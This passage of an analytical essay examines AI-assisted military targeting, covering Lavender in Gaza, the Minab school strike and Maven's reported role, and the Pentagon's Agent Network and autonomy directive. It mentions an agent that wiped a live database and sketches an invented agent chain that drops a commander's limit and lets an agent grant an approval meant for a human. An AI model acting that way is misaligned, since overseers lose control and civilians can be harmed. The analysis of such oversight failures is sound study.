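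A long target list does not prove that the number of targets had replaced the military objective. Hamas had tens of thousands of fighters, and its members are lawful targets whatever their rank, as even one of +972 Magazine's critical sources said. An army trying to destroy such a force would need many targets. Lowering the threshold for marking someone as a militant when the air force had spare capacity is much harder to explain this way, because spare capacity does not make a man more likely to be a militant.

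It is also hard to tell how much of the destruction was due to software. Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without it. But people gave the order of 7 October, and people decided to make warning shots optional and to use bombs of 1,000 or 2,000 pounds, which made up 90% of munitions in the first two weeks. The sources also disagree about timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two, while another described the permissive limit as policy for most of his service. The software contributed most clearly by removing the shortage of names that had kept earlier campaigns smaller.

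### Can a fixed limit be proportionate?

The IDF says it assesses proportionality for each strike and "not categorically". Officers told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks, nobody weighed the cases of junior militants individually. One of them, A., said "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist."

Numerical limits are not unlawful in themselves. A headquarters can use one to decide who must approve a strike, so that a colonel may authorise up to ten civilian deaths and a general must approve anything higher. The colonel must still refuse a strike that would kill eight civilians for very little military gain. A defender of the October order would probably read it this way, and the military's references to risk levels and special permission fit that reading. But if officers treat every strike below the limit as approved, they use the number in place of weighing civilian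 deaths against military gain, as in the ethical governor's table. Killing a cook in uniform would then justify up to 20 civilian deaths, the same as killing a man directing rocket fire.

The legal dispute thus depends heavily on what officers actually did when an estimate was, say, 12. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who side with the military and describe the tools as only a very preliminary part of targeting. Human Rights Watch accepts that forces may attack a commander at home but doubts that they considered the likely harm to civilians each time. It concludes that attacks would violate the laws of war if officers acted on the software's output without sufficient scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) goes further and argues that Lavender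 itself violates humanitarian law.

Ben Daniel raises a different objection, which would apply even if officers had weighed every strike honestly. He rightly points out that the legal test applies to each attack separately, so thousands of strikes can each pass even when the total harm is catastrophic. Governments can limit the total as a matter of policy, as Israel did for two days.

The military could resolve much of the factual dispute by releasing records for a random sample of strikes, but it has not done so. These records would include the evidence against each target, how long the review took, the civilian estimate and how old that estimate was, and the officer's reasons.

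### The record in 2026

More officers have since spoken in *'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. It features 24 Israeli intelligence officers, according to a website about the film (NAZA Documentary, 2026). In *The Real "NAZA"*, written for the pro-Israel media monitor HonestReporting, O'Donoghue (2026) accuses the film of selective editing and unsubstantiated allegations. Two dozen witnesses make it harder to dismiss the earlier accounts as the complaints of a few, but Abraham also reported the original story, so the Times investigation remains the better independent check. The IDF's statement, updated on 19 October 2026, still calls it "completely false" that the tools select targets autonomously or that the IDF uses them to strike unlawfully.

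Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. Israeli military officials disputed the ministry's counts during the fighting but reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000 in January 2026. The two sides still disagree about who the dead were. According to Ben Daniel, the army's deputy chief of staff called them all terrorists, but +972 Magazine reported that an internal Israeli intelligence database implied that 83% were civilians.

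When Kingsley's investigation appeared in December 2024, nobody had faced charges over the air campaign, though the military had dismissed two officers over a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers. Associated Press' *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of 5-year-old and paramedics* (2026) reported in August on the first criminal investigations into troops' conduct in Gaza. The investigations concern the deaths of five-year-old Hind Rajab and her family, and of 15 paramedics, rather than the bombing of homes using target lists.

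## The Minab school strike: several checks relying on one outdated record

In Gaza, the Israeli army had reportedly accepted that about one in ten names on its list was wrong. The school in Minab, in southern Iran, should have been much easier to identify correctly, because it was a fixed building with brightly painted walls and had had an online presence for years. US forces nevertheless struck it as part of a naval base, apparently because successive stages of the targeting process relied on the same outdated record.

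The attack came on the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US and Israeli war against Iran. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead by name, according to the Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. They were 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars puts the full death toll between 157 and 168.

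The evidence about who fired is strong. Munitions experts found that photographed fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country known to use Tomahawks in this war. The evidence about why is much weaker. The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The public account of the earlier stages therefore depends mostly on officials who spoke anonymously:

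| Stage | What reportedly went wrong | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Military label | The building still counted as part of a naval base | Unnamed officials; satellite images confirm the conversion to a school |
| Analyst's note of 2019 | It was in a tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed officials |
| Warnings about old data | Senior commanders bypassed them | Three unnamed sources |
| Maven Smart System | Unclear | Conflicting reports |
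| Target vetting | Unclear whether anyone requested it | Press reports |
| No-strike list | It was out of date, and work on updating it had stopped | A named former official |
| Approval | Commanders approved a strike based on old intelligence | Unnamed officials |

### A naval building that became a school

The school building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, the Iranians fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. The Associated Press found that it still lay within the same outer wall as the base. A recent photograph would have shown a playground, but the school would have looked like another naval building on a plan of the compound.

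The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, reportedly used that label to work out the strike coordinates without checking it against current imagery.

A US government analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not connected to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. A US official also told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago, and that the people developing targets did not know. The two accounts agree but may not be independent, because both could come from the same internal inquiry.

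The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs both systems. Its spokesperson responded only in general terms, pointing to the thorough work of its analysts.

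Old imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake. The New York Times reported that the pictures were seven years old, so they dated from about 2019. By then the building had been separate from the base for at least three years, so the painted field and new entrances should already have been visible. The Decoder adds that the building went through several reviews without anyone updating the database. Perhaps the reviewers used the pictures to confirm the building's location and took its purpose from the label.

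Other accounts of what planners believed complicate this explanation. In March, one person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the building had been on the target list as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot nearby. A United Nations mission later concluded that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. These accounts could all be partly true, because a base can contain a depot and receive a visit from a commander. But in each of them, someone had to believe that the building was military.

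### Warnings, vetting and approval

The most damaging allegation is that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Cohen repeats this earlier CNN finding in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets and prompted users to verify the old intelligence again.

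If this is right, the failure was partly a human decision to proceed. The number of targets carrying the alert would still matter, because officers are more likely to notice an alert on three targets in a thousand than one on most of them, which they would soon click through. But even a large number would have been manageable. If 600 of 1,000 targets had carried the alert and each had taken an hour to check, sixty analysts could have finished in one ten-hour day.

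Commanders could have first attacked the targets that could move, and left fixed sites with old records until somebody had looked at them. Their defenders could argue that a day's delay might have lost the element of surprise, and that some targets on the first day, such as Iran's supreme leader, would not have stayed in one place, but that argument doesn't apply to a building. The US and Israel had also chosen when the war would start.

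Target vetting, which is optional under US doctrine, might also have found the school. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but press reports do not establish whether it asked for vetting of this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. But the agency best placed to vet the target was the one whose label was wrong, and vetting would have helped only if the analysts had consulted something other than the existing record, such as new imagery or the tool containing the 2019 note.

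The legal review had the same weakness. Military lawyers take part in targeting at each level of command, but as Just Security points out, a lawyer who relies on an old DIA classification will not discover that it is false. The lawyer can correctly advise that a naval building is a lawful target. The commander can then approve the strike with an intelligence record, a legal opinion and a forecast of low civilian harm that all agree.

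Officers may have had another chance to stop the attack after the first missile hit. The UN mission found that two munitions struck the school a short time apart, and that the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Just Security counts three strikes. Nobody has publicly established whether officers could have seen the result of the first strike in time to stop the others, or whether they had programmed every missile in advance, which would have left no check between impacts.

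### What Maven did with the record

The Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir, combines intelligence and helps officers run operations. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* says it drew on satellite images, drone footage, intercepted messages and more than 150 other feeds to produce over 1,000 strike options on the first day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

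The case for such software is that there are too few people to review all the imagery. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an estimate by an executive of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. Without this kind of software, an armed force would mostly have had unwatched video, with too few analysts to look carefully at every building in Iran.

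Reports disagree about whether AI contributed to this strike. Much of the early attention went to Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, which was embedded in Maven. The Decoder relays earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while NDTV credits about the same number to Maven as a whole. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* contradicts the initial reports and finds that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets. Officials have also called an error by an AI mapping tool unlikely. But O'Connor cites media reports in which US officials listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

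Part of the disagreement is probably about what "suggesting a target" means. Image-recognition software can find a vehicle that no one had recorded, ranking software can prioritize sites already in a database, and a language model can write up a site's file. The school building apparently had its military label long before the war, so no AI system needed to discover it. Maven could still have moved it up a list, matched it with a Tomahawk or displayed it on the same screen as well-verified targets, but the public evidence doesn't establish which of these happened.

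People have made the same kind of mistake without this software. In 1999, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map. The naval base in Minab lies near the Strait of Hormuz, and human planners could easily have put it on a first-day target list, with the school included. The strike therefore probably didn't require AI. Just Security argues more narrowly that a tool that took in the old label with no way to verify it may have given the label "a false aura of analytical confidence".

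Central Command says that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster" and that people still make the decisions. This fits everything in the reported account, including the bypassed warnings. But someone approving a target on a screen can weigh only what the screen shows. If an alert about old data in one program did not carry over into the next, the approving officer would have had less information than the target developer.

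The supplier and the user can also each assume that the other will catch outdated records, so nobody looks for them. A software company can reasonably argue that the agency that owns a database has to keep it current, while an officer can reasonably expect a modern system that combines 150 feeds to detect when one contradicts another. A contract or an operating procedure has to assign the job of finding old records to someone by name.

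### The no-strike list

Separately from the target database, the military keeps no-strike lists of protected places such as hospitals, schools and mosques. If the school in Minab had been on one, its coordinates would have appeared both as a target and as a place not to attack, and even simple software could have detected the conflict.

Wes Bryant, who ran civilian-harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date when he worked there. The center, which the Pentagon created in late 2022 at the direction of Congress, had been working on updates. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut its staff heavily, and that work stopped. A former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

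The former official's claim is plausible but unproven. The list was unreliable before the cuts, and nobody knows whether a fully staffed office would have reached a primary school in Minab by February 2026. The cuts ended an effort to fix a check that was not working well. They also removed specialists who, in the weeks before the war, might have asked why a list of 1,000 targets contained so many old records.

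The cuts were a political decision, and there is no evidence that Maven's arrival caused them. Targeting skills were already in decline. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Automation did not create this shortage, but it allowed the military to fight a very large air campaign despite it.

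### Three checks that amount to one

Adding up the stages makes the process look much safer than it was. Suppose that three checks each miss 10% of the errors in a target list. If they are independent, meaning that an error which gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

If all three checks rely on the same record, an error in that record gets past all of them. The second and third checks then catch nothing the first one missed, and 1 error in 10 gets through.

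Real checks fall somewhere in between. Let *s* be the share of errors that no check can catch because the shared record hides them, and let *q* be the chance that a check misses any other error. Each check still misses 10% overall, so *s* + (1 − *s*)*q* = 0.1. The share that gets past all three is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*³.

If half of each check's misses come from the shared record, *s* is 0.05 and *q* is about 0.053. Together, the checks then miss almost exactly 1 in 20 errors, 50 times as many as independent checks would miss.

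US forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the war's first month. If 2% of the entries on a list that long were wrong at the start, an invented figure, there would be 260 errors to catch:

| How the three checks are related | Errors that get through | Wrong targets struck out of 13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,000 | 0.26 |
| Half of each check's misses come from the shared record | About 1 in 20 | About 13 |
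| All trust the same record | 1 in 10 | 26 |

Adding more checks that rely on the same record hardly helps. In the middle row, a fourth and a fifth reviewer would still leave about 13 wrong targets, because they would not reduce the share *s*. A single added check that used fresh imagery and missed 10% of errors would reduce the number to about 1.3.

Testing the checks one at a time would not reveal that they rely on the same record. An auditor would find that each of the three catches 90% of errors and would report good results. To measure the dependence, the auditor would have to put a false entry into the source database and follow it through every stage.

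In Minab, several sources outside the target record could have exposed the mistake: the analyst's note, recent satellite images, a good no-strike list and the school's own presence online. Some targeting experts hope that software can use such sources. For example, it could compare each target with a public service such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. This would probably have caught the school and cost little. But an opponent could mark a barracks as a school on a map that anyone can edit, so a mismatch should prompt somebody to look at the building, rather than automatically remove the building from the target list. Soon after the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon announced a programme of AI agents.

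Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies current procedures can produce the same errors faster.

### Where the saved time went

Faster software doesn't have to mean weaker checks. A command that prepares targets more quickly can spend the time it saves on verifying them, or on striking more of them, or it can manage with fewer people. An invented team shows how these choices combine. Its analysts each work ten hours a day:

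| Situation | Analysts | Targets per day | Preparation per target | Checking per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | 20 | 20 | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Software prepares the files | 20 | 80 | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Half the staff leave | 10 | 40 | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Leaders ask for 160 targets a day | 10 | 160 | 30 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

Each step is easy to defend when it is taken. The software quadruples output without shortening the checks. After the staff cut, the team still produces twice as many targets as it did by hand. Then demand rises, and the time for checking falls to seven and a half minutes, a sixteenth of what it was, without anyone having decided that this was enough.

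Having less time also limits how an analyst can check the record. An analyst with two hours can order a new image, search the internet or telephone a colleague who knows the area, but one with seven and a half minutes has time only to read the file. Time pressure therefore makes each reviewer more likely to miss something and makes the reviewers depend on the same record, which raises the share *s* of errors that no check can catch. A longer list makes both effects worse because more errors enter the process.

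Loss of expertise can make this hard to reverse. Once software prepares the files, fewer junior analysts spend weeks studying one stretch of coast, so fewer people would remember that the building at the end of the base had become a school. A command that later decides to restore the two-hour check may no longer have people who can do it well. The Minab reports don't show that Maven had already caused such a loss, and Shanahan's account suggests that much of the expertise had gone before Maven arrived.

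Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, blames the demand for more targets on how commanders use the tools. He told O'Connor that the systems mainly serve to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces and shipping in November. As in Gaza, it had been much easier to increase the number of targets than to make progress towards the objective.

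### Recklessness or negligence

In conclusions published in September 2026, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran said the strike killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile aimed at the base going astray (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

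The UN mission's key finding was that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target was worse than negligence, because the US had acted while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (Reuters, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, carried by The Jerusalem Post).

Just Security finds a war-crimes prosecution doubtful. It agrees that the US probably broke the law of armed conflict, in particular the rule of precautions, because it could clearly have verified a fixed building visible in unclassified satellite images. But to convict someone of intentionally attacking a civilian object under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must prove intent and knowledge. An officer who sincerely believed the school was a naval building had neither, however careless the belief. The US has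 not joined the court and treats an attack based on a reasonable, good-faith view of the target as lawful.

The two analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they consider different offences and make different assumptions about warnings. The mission accepts recklessness where Just Security requires knowledge. According to Just Security, commanders are unlikely to be criminally responsible unless somebody specifically warned them of the misclassification. CNN's sources describe warnings that the intelligence was old, not that this building was a school.

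A general warning that a target list is outdated is weak evidence that any particular target is wrong, but strong evidence that some are. If each target has a 2% chance of being wrong, an officer might honestly call the risk of striking any one of them acceptable. Across 1,000 targets, though, about 20 would be expected to be wrong, and the chance that none are is about one in 600 million. Commanders who knew that the list was badly out of date therefore knew that it almost certainly contained civilian buildings, though not which ones. The law mostly judges attacks one at a time and has no settled way to treat such knowledge.

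To hold individuals accountable, Just Security prefers the US military offence of dereliction of duty, which can be based on negligence. A prosecutor would need to show that a particular service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to carry it out. That is difficult when so many people share the work. The analyst wrote the note, officers used the official database, and lawyers reviewed the file they received. If CNN's account is accurate, the easiest people to identify would be those who bypassed the alerts.

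*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the UN mission's findings are not binding and that the mission received no reply to its three letters to Washington. The mission's conclusions about what US officers knew therefore rest on outside evidence. The White House responded that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility.

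### The investigation

An official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary US assessment had found the US at fault by 11 March, when the military opened a formal investigation. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April. According to Shalev, Cooper acknowledged on 19 May that the investigation had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Donald Trump told reporters in the summer he had not read the report and didn't think the US was responsible.

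The standard damage assessment after a strike has three stages, and the last is a full review of the imagery and other intelligence, usually by the DIA. Cohen reports that the first two were complete within a week but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. Sources attributed this to damage control. They recalled that the White House had been furious a year earlier, when a third-stage review contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and that the DIA's director later lost his job. A US official said instead that the independent investigation had replaced the third stage and that failures going back years had caused further delay.

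Even if the official is right, the secrecy limited what investigators could learn while US forces were still bombing Iran with target data from the same databases. Central Command let them interview only a handful of officers. Lewis considers checking the results afterwards more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision, because a force that doesn't check can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

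Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. Hegseth promised to release them "when the appropriate time is right". In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that his advisers had told staff to expect nothing before the 3 November elections. By late November 2026, Central Command had held the Minab report for about seven months. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened after a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

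## AI agents in US planning and targeting: who sets the rules and who checks them

On 25 June 2026, just under four months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon launched software meant to give commanders target options within seconds. It uses agents, AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Officials promise that commanders will still make every decision. But the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy applies only to weapons, so it doesn't cover software that just proposes targets. The other limits come from the law of war, bills in Congress and the companies that supply the AI models, one of which the Pentagon blacklisted in a dispute over the company's limits.

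### Options within seconds

The programme, Agent Network, builds on Palantir's Maven. According to CSIS, a Maven user can pick a target that image-recognition software has marked, see which weapons are nearby and compare them by criteria such as time to strike. The user clicks through each step. Agents could take several steps in a row and present only the result, which would save time but give the user fewer chances to notice that something was wrong.

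*DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a launch announcement from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options. The US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners, and Palantir and a newer firm, Lumbra, supply technology. The department promises rigorous testing, but the announcement gives no standard the agents must meet.

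MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, adds that the agents will support "predictive targeting". The term could mean forecasting where a known missile launcher will be in an hour, which officers could check against later sightings. It could also mean forecasting which people or buildings will become targets, which would be closer to Lavender's ratings in Gaza and much harder to check.

Agent Network is one of seven "pace-setting projects" that the Pentagon announced in January. Each project has one accountable leader and a tight timetable, and reports monthly to the deputy secretary, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* says Agent Network covers everything from campaign planning, where it overlaps with Thunderforge, to the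 kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it).

Some outsiders doubt that agents are ready for this work. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model will hallucinate whenever a task needs more computation than it can perform in the text it produces. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites this argument, but the argument barely applies to an agent that can write out long calculations or hand them to an ordinary route planner.

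Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, told Defense One that he worries more about a confident agent that nobody supervises, and mentioned one that had wiped a company's live database. A defence official outside the programme said that many Pentagon offices are starting to deploy agents and want people to build their own, and acknowledged that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. Having a single accountable leader for Agent Network doesn't help if a staff officer built the faulty agent.

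### What a person has to approve

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to allow people "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Taken together, the directive and the launch announcement divide the work like this:

| System | What the software may do | What people must do |
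|---|---|---|
| Agent Network | Scan data and present options | Make every targeting decision |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Find and track possible targets, time the shot, guide the weapon | Select the individual target or specific group |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Select and engage targets after activation | Activate it; they can intervene |
| Other autonomous weapon | Select and engage targets after activation | Authorise its use beforehand |

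Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks by missiles and other equipment. A Patriot battery defending an air base would probably be exempt, even though Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

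The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The deputy also receives the monthly reports on the pace-setting projects, which include one on drone swarms, so the same person tracks whether the projects are on time and can waive a requirement that slows them down. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, so outsiders can't easily tell how it works in practice.

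People often misunderstand the directive. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks that campaigners thought the department was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the department thought autonomous weapons were banned. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who described the directive as keeping a human "in the loop", although it permits weapons that choose their own targets.

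None of this applies to planning agents because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. Developers who substantially change an autonomous weapon's algorithms or intended targets need a new senior review. The directive does not require one for an agent that proposes targets, even if its developers replace the underlying model every month.

The department's promise that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" also depends on what "select" means. Suppose agents search 4,000 sites and show a commander five, and the commander picks one. In the directive's terms, the commander has selected the target. But getting from 4,000 sites to one means halving the list about 12 times, and the agents did nearly ten of those halvings. The commander had some influence on those ten by setting the priorities, if the agents applied them as intended.

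The wording of an option also affects who selects the targets. Under the directive, an operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of tank is too general. If an agent proposes "engage the launchers in this valley" and an officer approves, it may be unclear whether the officer has selected three known launchers or any launcher that appears there. A weapon that acts on the broader reading is selecting its own targets. Agents that draft options should therefore list each target.

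### A new command for drones

The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command has little to do with planning agents. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced it on 30 September as what would be the 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its approved mission is to help the forces build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems.

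*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a timetable issued on 30 November. The Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January and have the command working in an initial form by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress doesn't act.

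The command's armed drones would come under Directive 3000.09, so there is more written policy for them than for an AI agent that suggests where to send them. Differences of this kind are why Wood and colleagues argue that debates about military AI should deal with particular systems. A rule that a person must supervise a drone won't ensure that the person chose its target from good information.

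### Rewriting the directive

On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and review it every year. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum also keeps commanders at every level personally accountable, according to Small Wars Journal.

In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the speed and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version of the directive sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. An annual review could help, because AI models change too fast for a directive that stays the same for a decade, as the first version did from 2012. But it could also cause problems for developers, because a weapon can take years to test and the standard may change halfway through.

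The definitions are also disputed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system. This would close the largest gap, because agents that find targets and match weapons to them would need testing and review like the weapons themselves. However, it would be hard to decide where such a system ends, since a program that reads satellite pictures may support both strikes and flood relief. If every update to it needed approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, they would have too many updates to review each one carefully. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* prefers to update the existing definitions and considers newer terms such as "agentic warfare" confusing.

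Congress has been working on its own rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft that would define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, provide enough data for monitoring, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. These records would be particularly useful with AI agents, since investigators could see what each agent had received and passed on. A separate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), would set requirements for reviewing and verifying "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons, so it might also cover planning software.

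### When one agent briefs another

Agents often work in teams, in which a coordinating agent divides up a task and briefs the others. Each briefing restates the commander's intent in new words. An invented order shows how a limit can disappear on the way:

| From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Coordinating agent | Cut the garrison's supplies by Thursday. Keep the harbour open, because the town's food comes through it. Ask me before any strike near the clinic. |
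| Coordinating agent | Analysis agent | Find the garrison's main supply routes. The harbour also has civilian traffic. |
| Analysis agent | Weapons agent | Routes by tonnage: harbour quay, coast road, railway. |
| Weapons agent | Commander | Best option: destroy the quay. Two missiles, ready in 40 minutes. |

Every agent answered the message it received. The order to keep the harbour open was reworded as a remark about traffic, and the analysis agent then left it out because its task was to rank routes. A commander who remembers the order will reject an option that conflicts with it, but a deputy who takes over at midnight may not know about the order.

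Conversely, if the coordinating agent had written "avoid the waterfront", the analysis agent might have left out the coast road, and the commander would never have seen the best lawful option.

The instruction to ask first is especially likely to change meaning when agents pass it on. When a commander writes "ask me", "me" is the commander. If the coordinating agent copies the phrase into its own briefing, the next agent may ask the coordinating agent instead, which can answer in a second. The log will then contain a request and an approval that no person saw.

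Losses add up over handovers, as misread rules do over a long plan. Suppose that an order contains six limits, and each handover preserves each limit 97% of the time. If the losses are independent, all six survive four handovers with a probability of

0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48.

If the last agent also receives the original order and reads each limit correctly 97% of the time, it will apply all six in 0.97⁶ ≈ 83% of cases. Attaching the order to every message is therefore an easy improvement, but it isn't always possible, because an order may contain secrets that some agents or their users aren't cleared to see.

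Separate software can check the final option against a no-strike list or a boundary, so these limits needn't depend on messages. U.S. Army researchers regard conveying intent across a distributed team of soldiers and machines as a major scientific hurdle, and are testing an interface that lets leaders mark up a shared map. A line on the map can reach every agent unchanged, but a reason, such as the town's need for food, still has to be put into words.

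Evidence on how often agent teams fail this way is limited. Herding Cats' *The Digital Battle Staff*, a self-published essay, cites failure rates of 41% to 86.7% across several agent frameworks. It traces 68% of failures to the stages before or after the work, because the agents received an unclear task or nobody checked the result. Newer models would probably fail less often, and the figures don't come from military planning. But if the split is roughly right, making each agent better at its own task would address only about a third of the failures.

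Checks can also be missed because no agent is responsible for them, as can happen between a software supplier and its customer. One agent or person therefore needs the explicit job of comparing the final option with the original order.

### The supplier's rules

AI companies publish usage policies that forbid some uses of their models. For a planning staff, these policies work somewhat like an extra set of rules of engagement written by the supplier.

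In January the Pentagon ordered that its AI be available for "any lawful use", according to Arms Control Today. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the dispute became public in February. The Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. Yet *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) points out that Claude was running in Maven during the war with Iran.

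The Pentagon has a good argument that the government should set the limits on military AI, rather than the companies that supply it. Voters can remove a government but not a company's management, and a commander can't plan an operation around software that the supplier might withdraw halfway through. If several models worked together under different policies, a staff would also have to know which limits applied to each step.

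In the company's favor, a developer may know better than its customers where a model is unreliable. "Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons and its safeguards are department policy, which the Pentagon can waive or rewrite. Anthropic's condition therefore excluded a use that the government's own rules allow.

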